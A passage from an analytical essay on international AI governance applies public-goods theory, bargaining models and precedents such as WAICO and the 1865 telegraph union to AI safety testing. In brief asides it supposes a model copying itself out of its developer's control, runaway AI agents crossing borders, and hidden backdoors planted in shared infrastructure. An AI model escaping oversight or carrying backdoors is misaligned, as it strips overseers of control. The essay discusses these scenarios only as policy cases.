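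Both versions borrow from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fail them. Shlomit Wagman, who spent years designing and evaluating those rules, made a similar proposal in Fortune (2026), arguing that the coalition behind the rules was wide enough to make evasion costly. The precedent gives the small-group view only limited support, because the threat behind the lists depends heavily on the United States. By Trager's own account, banks avoid listed countries partly because they fear billion-dollar fines and the loss of the relationships they need to clear dollars.

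Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr would start with middle powers, states with considerable economic and diplomatic weight that trail the United States and China in AI. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of their October article for Project Syndicate, names India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union. These countries would open their combined markets only to models that had passed independent audits and compulsory pre-release testing. They would also share testing facilities and an incident-monitoring system, and bring a joint agenda to the June 2027 AI summit in Geneva.

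As with the k-group, a few states can be enough, in this case if their combined market is worth more to a developer than compliance costs. Suppose testing and audits would cost a developer 10, and each of five middle-power markets earns it a profit of 4. A country that insists on tests by itself will lose the product. Three countries that insist together are worth 12 to the developer, so it will comply. The other two then get tested models without having risked losing the product, so the question of who goes first arises again.

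There is good evidence that a large market can make American companies follow its rules without Washington's agreement. Trager et al. cite the European Union's 2016 privacy regulation, after which Apple, Google, Facebook and Microsoft adopted European privacy policy to keep their access to the European market. But the European Union could act as one market with one law, whereas India, Brazil and Japan would have to agree on the tests and keep to them when a developer threatened to leave.

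### Pressure on a state that controls the inputs

Trade pressure works when the target needs what the group can withhold and the group can do without what the target might withhold in return. This is true for most small and medium-sized states, but it may not be for the United States and China, where the most important AI developers are based.

In June 2026 the United States showed, apparently without meaning to, how much it could withhold. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the company concluded it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, and that the public did not get Fable 5 back for 18 days. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, drew the lesson that American domestic policy could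 cut other countries off from frontier AI as collateral damage. A government that threatens to ban American models over a missing safety test threatens its own businesses with the same loss of access, without the revenue a tariff would raise.

Middle powers have more leverage through the machines and materials needed for AI chips. Trager's article lists Dutch lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, along with German optical equipment, South Korean memory, and Japanese and Taiwanese chipmaking materials. American developers depend on these suppliers and could not replace them quickly. But suppliers that withheld these goods would lose their best customers, and nearly all of their governments rely on American military protection. The United States also claims authority over some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, so these governments would not have full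 control over whether to withhold them.

A bargain might serve middle powers better than a threat. The research organisation Forethought has discussed a deal in which they keep supplying chips and the United States keeps providing access to frontier AI. It worries that Washington could change its mind once it had superintelligence and no longer needed its allies. In the repeated game, d collapses when one side expects to be able to do without the other. Forethought suggests giving the allies kill switches that could destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. It is hard to imagine any American government agreeing to this, but the deal's apparent need for such a device shows how weak an ordinary promise would be.

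The group has less left to withhold from China, because American and allied export controls already keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of the country. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms are nevertheless starting to make near-frontier chips with older machines, and will almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end chip dies in 2026. An offer to restore access might sway Beijing more than a threat to deny it. But Trager and his co-authors expected certification to be necessary and probably not sufficient for buying such technology. Governments also restrict it for other reasons, so China could meet every safety standard and still not get the machines.

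Closing markets would not put much more pressure on Chinese developers. MacCarthy (2026) notes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China has approved no American models and that American companies officially do not serve Chinese users, so developers in each country already do without much business from the other. American businesses do use Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run. MacCarthy cites an estimate that these models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. A ban would mainly affect those users, and Chinese developers would lose little revenue because they give the models away.

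China can also retaliate. Steptoe's *China Imposes Export Bans on European Companies in Retaliation Against EU Sanctions* (2026) describes a case unrelated to AI and warns that broader Chinese measures could hamper Europe's defence modernisation.

Trager still thinks that China and the United States would probably join the organisation he proposes, especially if their trading partners did. His case is more plausible for companies than for governments. A developer with customers in thirty certified countries has a commercial reason to want its home country certified too, and may lobby for it. It is uncertain whether that lobbying would outweigh a government's fear of falling behind its rival, and such a government would consider much more than lost sales.

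A group of middle powers could avoid the confrontation by funding an evaluation body themselves and pressing nobody to join. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for research proposals worth about 10 million dollars, lists independent evaluation and the neutral verification of agreements among the roles open to them. World B's arithmetic suggests that two or three willing governments could cover the cost, but the body would also need models to evaluate. To test the most capable ones before release, it would have to get them from American and Chinese companies, whose governments would have contributed nothing and could forbid the companies to cooperate.

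## The view that it depends on the kind of good

In worlds A and B, the evaluation body needs 30 units, and it doesn't matter which states supply them. Many international arrangements work differently. A country that spends heavily on preventing drug-resistant infections can still import them from a neighbour that does nothing. In contrast, one laboratory can develop a vaccine that protects people everywhere. Some economists therefore think that how contributions combine matters more than the number of powerful states.

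### Sum, maximum and minimum

Economists traditionally assumed that public goods are summation goods, meaning that the amount is the sum of what each member provides. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other kinds. With a best-shot good, the largest single contribution sets the amount for everyone, and with a weakest-link good, the smallest does.

Suppose four states contribute 8, 6, 4 and 1 units of effort.

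| Kind of good | Amount everyone receives | Effect of one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | 8 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 19 | The amount rises to 20, whichever state adds the unit |
| Best-shot | 8 | The amount rises to 9 if the state contributing 8 adds the unit, and otherwise stays the same |
| Weakest-link | 1 | The amount rises to 2 if the state contributing 1 adds the unit, and otherwise stays the same |

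With a summation good, a unit from one state adds as much as a unit from any other, so each state would rather another state supplied it. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. If three states supply 8, 6 and 4 units, the 6 and the 4 add nothing to the 8. The two states behind the leader could stop work and lose nothing, and the leader has a reason to add a unit only if its own benefit covers the cost.

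With a weakest-link good, the state contributing 1 cannot free ride, because no other state's effort can replace its own. The strongest state can still help. If it gave 3 of its 8 units to the weakest state, the contributions would be 5, 6, 4 and 4, and the amount of the good would rise from 1 to 4 with the same total effort.

Hirshleifer concluded that voluntary contributions fall least short of the ideal with a weakest-link good, further short with a summation good, and furthest short with a best-shot good. The example of ten states deciding how much to test AI models illustrates part of this. Each unit of testing was worth 1 to every state, and a state's first unit cost it 0.5 and its second cost it 1.5.

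| Kind of good | Amount if each state decides alone | Amount that is best for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | 10 | 100 |
| Best-shot | 1 | 10 |
| Weakest-link | 1 | 1 |

In the weakest-link case, one unit each is already ideal. Raising the amount further would take a second unit from all ten states, and each would give up 1.5 to gain 1. In the best-shot case, one state does only one unit, although the ten together would gain 10 from a second. The summation and best-shot goods fall short by the same proportion here, so the example is too simple to reproduce Hirshleifer's finding that best-shot goods do worst.

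Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the ranking on people who contributed one after another. Free riding was least common with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot goods. Governments have more at stake than laboratory volunteers, but the pattern at least does not depend on everyone being as calculating as the theory assumes.

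With weakest-link goods, the difficulty is instead that contributors have to trust one another. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* reproduces a textbook game in which each of two players can pay 1 to contribute, and each receives 2 if both do. A player should contribute only if the other is at least 50 per cent likely to contribute. With ten players and the same payoffs, each needs at least an even chance that all nine others will contribute. If the nine decide independently, each has to be about 93 per cent likely to contribute. Such a group could fail to provide the good even if no member wanted to free ride.

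Uncertainty about how much investment is enough makes cooperation harder. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments on climate cooperation in which participants had to invest enough together to avert a catastrophe. When they did not know the threshold, investment collapsed, even among people who preferred to cooperate and understood the stakes.

### How much the distribution of power still matters

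Scott Barrett applied these ideas to world politics in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). In a review of the book, Anomaly (2009) describes its spectrum of goods, from those that one country can supply to those that need every country. Slowing climate change is somewhere in the middle, because it depends on large emitters such as the United States but hardly on small ones such as Monaco.

In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett gave examples of worlds A and B. Polio vaccines resembled world A, because the United States alone gained enough to justify the whole cost. A private American charity paid for the research, and the whole world now uses the results. The physics laboratory CERN resembled world B, because building it alone would probably not have been worthwhile for any one country, and several European governments shared the cost.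 The dispute between Kindleberger and Snidal therefore still applies to best-shot goods, although most states do not have to contribute to them.

In *Global Public Goods*, a presentation for the United Nations, Sandler (2023) argues that inequality between countries helps with best-shot goods, because at least one country is then likely to be rich enough to act. If several are rich enough, they have to decide which one will. With weakest-link goods, a more equal distribution of income helps, because more countries can afford their share. If some can't, a dominant country or an international institution may have to support them, and the stronger countries can free ride on one another's support. So the decline of a leading state could make some goods harder to supply and have little effect on others.

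The strongest evidence against relying on this classification comes from environmental agreements. Protecting the ozone layer and limiting climate change are both summation goods, since it makes no difference where emissions are cut. Governments largely succeeded with ozone, but the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases achieved little. Barrett attributed much of the difference to the design of the agreements. The amended ozone treaty compensated developing countries for the cost of complying and restricted trade with countries that stayed out, while Kyoto gave key countries little reason to join. Anomaly found this explanation incomplete, because industry had cheap substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals but none for fossil fuels.

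Both explanations rely on something besides the kind of good. Barrett's own framework allows for this, since it also considers differences among countries and the design of institutions. A government that knows the kind of good can work out whose contribution matters and what is likely to go wrong, but it will still know rather little about whether anyone will fix the problem.

### Agreements that hold by themselves

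Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, distinguished two kinds of problem by whether states are tempted to break an agreement. In a coordination problem, all gain from making the same choice and none gains by departing from it alone. Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967 to reduce accidents involving cross-border traffic, and its neighbours did not have to threaten it to stop it switching back. In a collaboration problem, such as the prisoner's dilemma, each state gains by cheating, so an agreement needs ways to detect cheating and secure compliance.

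Stein considered an agreement self-enforcing only if leaving it would immediately hurt the state that left, regardless of how others responded. The arrangement in the last section, in which two states shared incident reports, each for fear that the other would stop, would not qualify. Stein doubted that states would often cooperate like this without a formal agreement, because they fear for their survival and cannot count on dealing with each other indefinitely.

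States that agree they need a common standard may still disagree about which one. A poor standard can also survive once everyone uses it, as Barrett thinks may have happened with the QWERTY keyboard. He adds that a country may even profit from having its own standard, as when a separate television standard reduces the competition its manufacturers face.

### Sorting the AI arrangements

In Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, leading scientists from China and the West call for an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together. AI safety includes several goods that states would have to supply in different ways.

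Evaluation methods look like a best-shot good. Once one capable institute has worked out how to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can publish the method for everyone, and an inferior method from another institute adds little. Sandler similarly classes the development of best practices in finance and farming as a best-shot good. Test results fit this category less well, because ten teams attacking the same model will probably find different flaws, and the number of known flaws is closer to the sum of what each team finds.

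A country that supplies a best-shot good for its own reasons will choose which problem to solve. Barrett quotes an estimate that in 2000 only a tenth of the world's medical research money went to the nine-tenths of disease that afflicts the poorest people. AI evaluators in rich countries could similarly neglect languages that few people there speak.

Agreeing on technical vocabulary and test formats is a coordination problem. If evaluators in one country count a model's refusal to answer as a pass and evaluators in another leave refusals out, nobody can compare their scores, and neither country benefits from the mismatch. Mengesha points to the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard classification of nuclear incidents, which lets organisations interpret one another's reports without arguing over terms during a crisis. AI incidents may be harder to classify. For example, it is not obvious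 how serious it is if a model copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. Disagreements over such cases could delay agreement on a common vocabulary even if no state wanted to cheat.

Applying safeguards to every dangerous model looks like a weakest-link good, because a criminal needs only one capable model without them. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, model conflicts where the defenders depend on their weakest member and the attackers on their best attempt. Good safeguards can therefore exist and still fail to protect people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that some kinds of incident may persist even though established practices could prevent them, and that developing better tools does little to get those tools adopted. Barrett describes the same problem with drug resistance,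 which doctors and governments could largely stop with methods they already have.

The weakest-link rule can also lead careful developers to weaken their safeguards. Mengesha notes that Anthropic has left room to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them, and regards this as a relaxation of commitments that does nothing to reduce the harm. In the earlier example, a developer contributing 8 has little reason to contribute its last 7 units when a competitor contributes 1. That reasoning would be sound if the least guarded model alone determined the danger, but two unguarded models are probably more dangerous than one because more people will find and misuse them, so the extra safeguards still do some good.

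Hirshleifer explained weakest-link goods with an imaginary low-lying island on which each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast, and the sea comes in over the lowest one. Brooks objected that an inhabitant who distrusts a neighbour can build a dyke around their own land. If two owners divide a square island equally, each has a coastline two sides long, but a dyke around their own land must be three sides long. It costs half as much again, but it works whatever the neighbour does. A wealthy country could likewise protect its hospitals and banks against the misuse of models it does not control. Countries that cannot afford such defences would remain dependent on the least careful developer.

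Incident information looks like a summation good. Each report adds a case that developers and regulators can learn from, and most of the value does not depend on any single report. Reports from countries with frontier developers are more valuable, so the good is close to what Sandler calls a weighted sum. But whoever holds the information can withhold it and has strong reasons to, because they would bear the embarrassment and possible penalties while others got most of the benefit.

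A fast-moving incident is different, because one government's silence can leave other countries unprepared even if everyone else shares information. Barrett gives the example of SARS. China concealed the outbreak, so other countries could not prepare before the disease spread around the world within weeks. China had no legal duty to report it, because international health rules at the time required reports of only plague, cholera and yellow fever. For a runaway AI agent that could cross borders in minutes, incident information would be more like a weakest-link good than one that depends on the sum of countries' contributions.

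### Refused access and lost time

Ho and colleagues assumed that a large international safety project would get access to models through agreements with the leading developers. Because developers and their home governments can refuse that access, testing models before release is a club good, even though the testing method is open to everyone.

The ability to exclude people can help fund a good. Sandler notes that clubs can charge for use, as the satellite network INTELSAT did. This is harder with AI evaluation because developers control access to the models, while others would run and pay for the tests. A government may also refuse a rival's money because it distrusts the rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that a participant could place hidden backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure.

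Anomaly raised another problem with the idea of public goods. Barrett had extended the idea to human rights and human cloning, where people disagree about what counts as a benefit. Nearly every government wants to prevent an AI-assisted biological attack, but governments agree much less on whether a model's answers about politics or religion are harmful. A shared test of those answers may benefit some governments and be a nuisance to others.

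A common standard can turn from a coordination problem into a collaboration problem even if its wording stays the same. Suppose two states each gain 2 if both follow the standard, because their test results are then comparable. The standard also makes developers pause before releasing a model. Each state's pause gives the other state a safety benefit of 4 and lowers its own payoff by 1 or 3, depending on how fierce the competition is.

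| Cost of the pause | Each state if both follow | State that departs alone | State that follows alone | Each state if neither follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | −3 | 0 |

If pausing lowers each state's payoff by 1, leaving the agreement reduces a state's payoff from 5 to 4, so the agreement holds without enforcement. If pausing lowers it by 3, leaving raises a state's payoff from 3 to 4. Both states then have a reason to leave, and if both do, they get nothing. Leaving becomes worthwhile once the loss from pausing exceeds 2, the value of comparable results. A single document could contain definitions that everybody keeps using and a waiting period that developers quietly drop.

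Blomquist and colleagues consider whether the great powers might supply safety as a by-product of pursuing their own interests, for example by setting and enforcing standards that protect their technological lead. They warn that great powers acting separately could also intensify the race. In the example, a faster race gives states more to lose by pausing, so a state trying to strengthen its own position could undermine the common standard.

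### Predictions for each arrangement

Kindleberger's theory implies that all these arrangements will struggle without a leader. Snidal's implies that each can succeed where a few states gain enough to provide it. If the kind of good matters most, some arrangements should do well and others badly in the same year, under the same distribution of power. This pattern would support the view without proving it, because the arrangements also differ in cost. Delaying a profitable model, for example, costs much more than agreeing on terms.

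| Arrangement | Kind of good or problem | Expected result | Evidence against the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing evaluation methods | Best-shot good | A few well-funded institutes publish methods without a treaty and neglect harms that fall mainly on other countries | Methods appear only after many states agree to share the cost |
| Common vocabulary and test formats | Coordination problem | Rival states adopt the same ones without penalties, after some argument over whose to use | States agree on a format and soon abandon it |
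| Testing unreleased models | Club good | Only evaluators whom developers and their home governments trust get access | Developers routinely admit evaluators from rival states |
| Safeguards on every dangerous model | Weakest-link good, and a collaboration problem where safeguards cost time | Protection stays close to the level of the least careful developer | Careless developers catch up without payment or pressure |
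| Incident reports | Summation good that holders can withhold | Holders report too little, and mostly what others would discover anyway | Companies and governments volunteer serious incidents that nobody else had noticed |

The prediction about safeguards is the hardest to check, because outsiders often learn how good a developer's safeguards are only when someone gets past them.

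## The view that rivalry will produce competing institutions

Rival states will have common definitions and test formats only if they agree on whose to use, and a fourth group of theorists expects that they often won't. These theorists think powerful states each supply their own institutions, and may pay for them partly to keep other countries from joining a rival's.

### Two blocs and two standards

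In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that states could usually choose among several deals that would leave everyone better off, and that they fought over which one to choose. Keohane had asked why states with a common interest fail to reach a deal. Krasner studied broadcasting, satellites, telephone networks and the radio spectrum. Two countries that transmit on the same frequency both lose, so both want a rule for sharing frequencies. But "first come, first served" suits countries that already have transmitters and satellites. Developing countries, many of which had few of either, used their votes in the International Telecommunication Union to get some places reserved for latecomers.

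Suppose two blocs of states are each choosing a standard for testing AI models. Bloc 1 prefers standard X, which its laboratories wrote, and bloc 2 prefers Y.

| Outcome | Bloc 1 receives | Bloc 2 receives |
|---|---|---|
| Both use X | 3 | 2 |
| Both use Y | 2 | 3 |
| They use different standards | 1 | 1 |

This is a coordination problem, so a common standard would hold without enforcement, but reaching one is harder. If the blocs chose at the same time, without talking or knowing which would give way, in equilibrium each would pick its own favourite with a probability of two-thirds. They would end up with different standards five times in nine. Each would receive about 1.67 on average, less than the 2 it would get if both used the other's standard.

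Krasner described three ways a powerful state can get the deal it prefers. It can decide who takes part, move first, or change what the others stand to gain. If one bloc publishes a standard and its companies build it into their products before the other bloc has a draft, the other's best option is to adopt that standard. Both blocs know this, so each has a reason to rush.

### When the rival's gain counts as a loss

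So far each bloc has cared only about its own payoff. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, objected that states with no government above them also care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with others, because a partner may later become an enemy. If each bloc subtracts r times the other's payoff from its own, bloc 2 values the outcomes as shown in the table.

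| Outcome | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use Y | 3 | 2.6 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Both use X | 2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| They use different standards | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Bloc 2 values a common standard X at 2 − 3r and separate standards at 1 − r, so it rejects X once r exceeds 0.5. Bloc 1 rejects Y above the same threshold. Each bloc then keeps its own standard, and together they receive 2 instead of 5.

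The threshold depends on how unequal the deal is. A compromise standard with payoffs of 2.6 for bloc 1 and 2.4 for bloc 2 would hold until r passed 0.875. Compensation can also make agreement possible. With r at 0.8, bloc 2 would accept X if bloc 1 gave it slightly more than a third of a unit, perhaps by paying for a shared laboratory, and bloc 1 would still prefer this to separate standards. At r = 1 the game becomes purely competitive, and no compensation can make both blocs prefer agreement.

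The argument depends on how large r is in practice. Robert Powell argued in 1991 that states worry about a rival's gains when the rival could turn them into a military threat. If so, r should be low for shared vocabulary and much higher for details of how a model breaks into computers. That same year, Snidal argued in reply to Grieco that the worry also fades as the number of states grows, because a state that turns down a good deal with one rival falls behind all the others that accept. Several comparable powers might then agree on standards more easily than two would, the opposite of what Kindleberger expected.

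### Who gets to write the standard

Power may matter less here than Krasner thought, since a weaker side can win if it is better organised. In *Setting International Standards* (2003), Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe used a survey of American and European companies to study who shapes the work of ISO and IEC. Each European country had one main standards body, which kept firms informed and took their views to the international committees. The United States had many competing bodies, and American firms often learned of a proposal too late to change it easily. They then bore the cost of switching to a standard that others had written. Singapore's red-teaming specification fits this account, since a small state wrote the proposal that larger ones are now discussing.

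Daniel Drezner gave more weight to power in *All Politics Is Global* (2007). He treated the states with the largest domestic markets as the great powers in regulation, and argued that the outcome depends on whether those states agree with each other and whether other states agree with them.

| | Other states' views are close to a great power's | Other states' views are far from the great powers' |
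|---|---|---|
| Great powers agree | Harmonised standards | Club standards, which the great powers impose on the rest |
| Great powers disagree | Rival standards, each with its own followers | Sham standards, which governments sign and do not enforce |

The United States and the European Union have rival standards for genetically modified food, and each has recruited other countries to its approach. Sham AI standards would pass a test of whether an arrangement exists but fail a test of whether it changes conduct.

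States that dislike an existing institution can also found another. Julia Morse and Robert Keohane (2014) called this "competitive regime creation" in *Contested Multilateralism*, and distinguished it from a milder strategy in which dissatisfied states move an issue to an existing body that suits them better. One of their cases of competitive regime creation is the International Renewable Energy Agency, which Germany and its partners founded in 2009 because they thought the older International Energy Agency favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power.

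Building rival institutions wastes money, but it can still leave states better off than having none. In the ten-state example, suppose the states split into two groups of five and each group builds its own evaluation body for 30. If each body serves its members as well as a shared one would, the ten states gain 40 overall, compared with 70 from a shared body and nothing without one. Rivalry can also reduce free riding, because a leader that wants followers may pay their share. This is the strongest argument for the view, but a leader competing for followers will supply whatever attracts them, and most governments want training and affordable technology more than safety tests.

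### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the clearest candidate for a rival institution in AI. The Chinese government proposed it on 26 July 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). It was founded on 16 July 2026, when representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai and so became founding members, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). President Xi Jinping announced the new body the next day, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

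The agreement has been signed but needs three ratifications to enter into force, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who has analysed the text article by article. China approved it first, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), published on 10 November. Russia's government followed on 18 November, as Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reports. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, and the same date for Russia's own resolution. The date probably applies only to the resolution, since China and Russia make only two of the three ratifications.

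The organization is based in Shanghai, and its founders include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Indonesia and Pakistan. Fudan University (2026) records that Iran, Vietnam, Sudan and several others signed on 31 July, and by 12 August there were 38 signatories. None was a member of the G7 or the European Union.

Magliveras lists six functions:

- matching members that need AI with members that can supply it
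- building members' capacity to use AI
- coordinating AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- supporting joint science and open-source software
- promoting global governance of AI in step with the United Nations
- working with other international organisations

Under the purposes in WAICO's agreement, members commit to address AI's risks together and to promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy. But none of the organisation's six functions involves testing models or receiving incident reports, and the agreement covers only civilian AI. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, lists capacity building, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN as the organisation's three priorities. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized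 department on AI ethics* reports that Iran proposed a department for AI ethics at WAICO's first summit, in Beijing. Members could add safety work later, since the governing Council can set up new bodies.

China cannot dictate the Council's decisions, because each member has one vote and the Council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those present and voting. With 38 members, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 could pass a decision, with or without China. Its influence would come through other routes. Anna Sytnik, in *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority"), a column in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, notes that the agreement sets no limit on one donor's share of the funding and creates no permanent, independent body of technical experts, although WAICO is meant to coordinate technical standards. Her criticism carries more weight because she supports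 Russian membership and sits on a Russian expert council for BRICS, the group of large emerging economies.

China has also offered developing countries 5,000 training places and promised its weather-warning system to 30 countries. Xinhua presents WAICO as a step towards making AI an "international public good". Most of this is not a public good in the economist's sense, because China decides who receives the training and the technology. A leader that wanted members would choose benefits like these. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* adds that WAICO does not need authority in order to shape how countries use AI. A ministry that trains its staff on Chinese tools and buys Chinese systems will probably adopt the testing methods that come with them.

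### American dominance and the countries in between

US AI policy is openly competitive. In January 2025, an executive order by President Trump made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting American AI systems to allies and countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The main US-led coalition, Pax Silica, aims to secure a supply of AI and chips that does not depend on China.

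Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, contrasts WAICO's treaty with an American approach built from executive orders and companies' own proposals, which no legislature has voted on. Görgen, an adviser in Brazil's development ministry, fears that institutions designed only in Washington and allied forums would serve their members and leave everyone else to manage the consequences. This concern helps explain why a government might join WAICO without wanting to oppose the United States.

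The 2026 gatherings showed a split between the US and China, but countries did not divide neatly between them. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a July dialogue, describes the general direction. More than 100 countries sent representatives to the Shanghai conference that month, but most did not sign the agreement. Seven of the eleven BRICS members signed, while India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not. Sytnik notes that the declaration from the BRICS summit in Delhi in September welcomed the Shanghai conference without mentioning WAICO. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, and Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the evaluation network NAAIMES.

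Washington may try to end this double membership. *China urges Indonesia to back global AI initiative amid US rivalry* (Sajid, 2026) describes reports that the US government planned to write to signatories of its "AI Opportunity Statement", warning them against initiatives with incompatible requirements. According to Sytnik, the draft raised the possibility of excluding countries that also joined the Chinese system. China replied that it opposed forcing countries to take sides.

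Such a threat is meant to isolate China, but it could push some governments towards China and into whatever standards it promotes. Suppose that access to American AI is worth 3 to a country, access to Chinese AI is worth 2, and meeting each coalition's requirements subtracts 1. The country gets 3 by joining both. If the threat forces it to choose, it gets 2 from the American coalition or 1 from the Chinese one, so it drops China and is 1 worse off. But a country that values the two the other way round will drop the United States.

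### Overlapping bodies and narrow rules

Rival institutions can cooperate. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, Kal Raustiala and David Victor (2004) coined the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions that deal with the same subject and have no authority over one another. Keohane and Victor (2011) argued in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* that such a set can work better than a single treaty when governments' interests differ widely, because states can move ahead on one part of the problem without waiting for agreement on the rest. The renewable energy case gives this argument some support, since the two energy agencies became partners within a few years and ran a joint database of national policies.

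In AI, the ISO/IEC committee already brings American and Chinese delegates together, and countries such as Kenya could carry testing methods from one group to the other. WAICO's agreement refers to the UN, whose Secretary-General attended the signing. China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, though Beijing gives up little by making an offer that Washington will almost certainly decline. World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from a project with Chinese and British co-leaders, treats fragmentation as a danger and proposes a framework centred on the UN. It also blames export controls and a zero-sum mindset, which is unlikely to persuade American officials. Countries could belong to both energy agencies without anyone threatening to expel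 them, an advantage that AI bodies lack.

Rivals have also agreed on narrow safety rules in worse times. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, after years of dangerous encounters between their warships. Commanders had to signal their intentions and could no longer aim their guns at the other side's ships in mock attacks. Officers from the two navies met each year to review what had gone wrong, even in the tense early 1980s. The rules gave neither navy an advantage, so even a state that cared a great deal about relative gains could accept them. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi likewise affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

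The naval precedent is limited because each captain could see whether the other ship had aimed its guns, while a government usually cannot see what a foreign laboratory does with a model before release. The precedent fits rules about visible conduct, such as warning a country that an AI agent has entered its networks, better than it fits limits on training.

Some fragmentation may also be useful, because several evaluators can catch each other's mistakes. If two bodies each miss a dangerous ability in a model 20 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 4 per cent of the time. The true figure is higher because real evaluators share methods and therefore blind spots. The benefit disappears if each bloc tests only its own models. American evaluators can download and test Chinese open models, but Chinese evaluators have less access to American models, because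 companies keep most of them on their own servers.

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed these considerations early, in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They argued that a single body would have more political weight and would spare governments the cost of attending many forums, but that it would be slow and would have to choose between strict rules that few states accepted and weak rules that many did. They concluded that a well-designed central body could be worth having, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation, which they expected to continue for the time being.

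The number of bodies did keep growing, apart from one merger in 2024 between the Global Partnership on AI, a forum founded in 2020, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Governments have since added the evaluation network, a Council of Europe convention, a UN scientific panel, a UN dialogue that first met in July 2026, and WAICO. The paper also looks right about the dilemma between strict and broad arrangements. WAICO has 38 signatories and no testing function, while NAAIMES runs joint tests with ten members. The UN includes everyone, but Magliveras expects no binding rules from its AI bodies.

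Since the paper was published, the two leading AI powers have stayed out of each other's institutions, with the United States in NAAIMES and China in WAICO. When the two governments agreed in September 2026 to warn each other about AI incidents, they planned a separate channel instead of using either body.

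## How comparable international institutions came about

Governments had to settle who would supply common rules, warnings and inspections long before AI. Six cases from 1865 to 2001 allow a rough test of the four views because they differ in the distribution of power and the kind of good involved. Governments or companies built something that worked in five of the cases, but the sixth produced nothing.

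### Telegraph lines across Europe

In the early 1860s a telegram that crossed several European countries could fall under more than one set of rules, because states had signed separate conventions at Brussels and Berne in 1858. Napoleon III of France invited other governments to Paris to agree on a replacement, according to ITU's *The 1865 International Telegraph Conference*, a history by the UN agency that grew out of the telegraph union. Twenty states took part. A committee mostly of heads of national telegraph services met sixteen times, and delegates signed the new convention on 17 May 1865, eleven weeks after the conference opened. It made Morse code compulsory, set a single tariff for nearly every country and priced cross-border messages in francs.

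France, Prussia, Austria and Russia were all great powers, so no state could dictate to the continent. Britain, the world's leading economy, did not attend the telegraph conference because private companies ran its telegraphs and the treaty needed the signature of a national authority. The delegates expected the British companies to follow the rules anyway, and Britain joined after its government bought the companies in 1870.

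Each state kept paying for its own telegraph lines, and from 1868 the members also had a small permanent bureau in Berne. The union needed no penalties, because leaving would have made telegrams abroad slower and more expensive for a state's own citizens. It survived the war of 1866, in which one signatory, Prussia, fought another, Austria, and annexed a third, Hanover.

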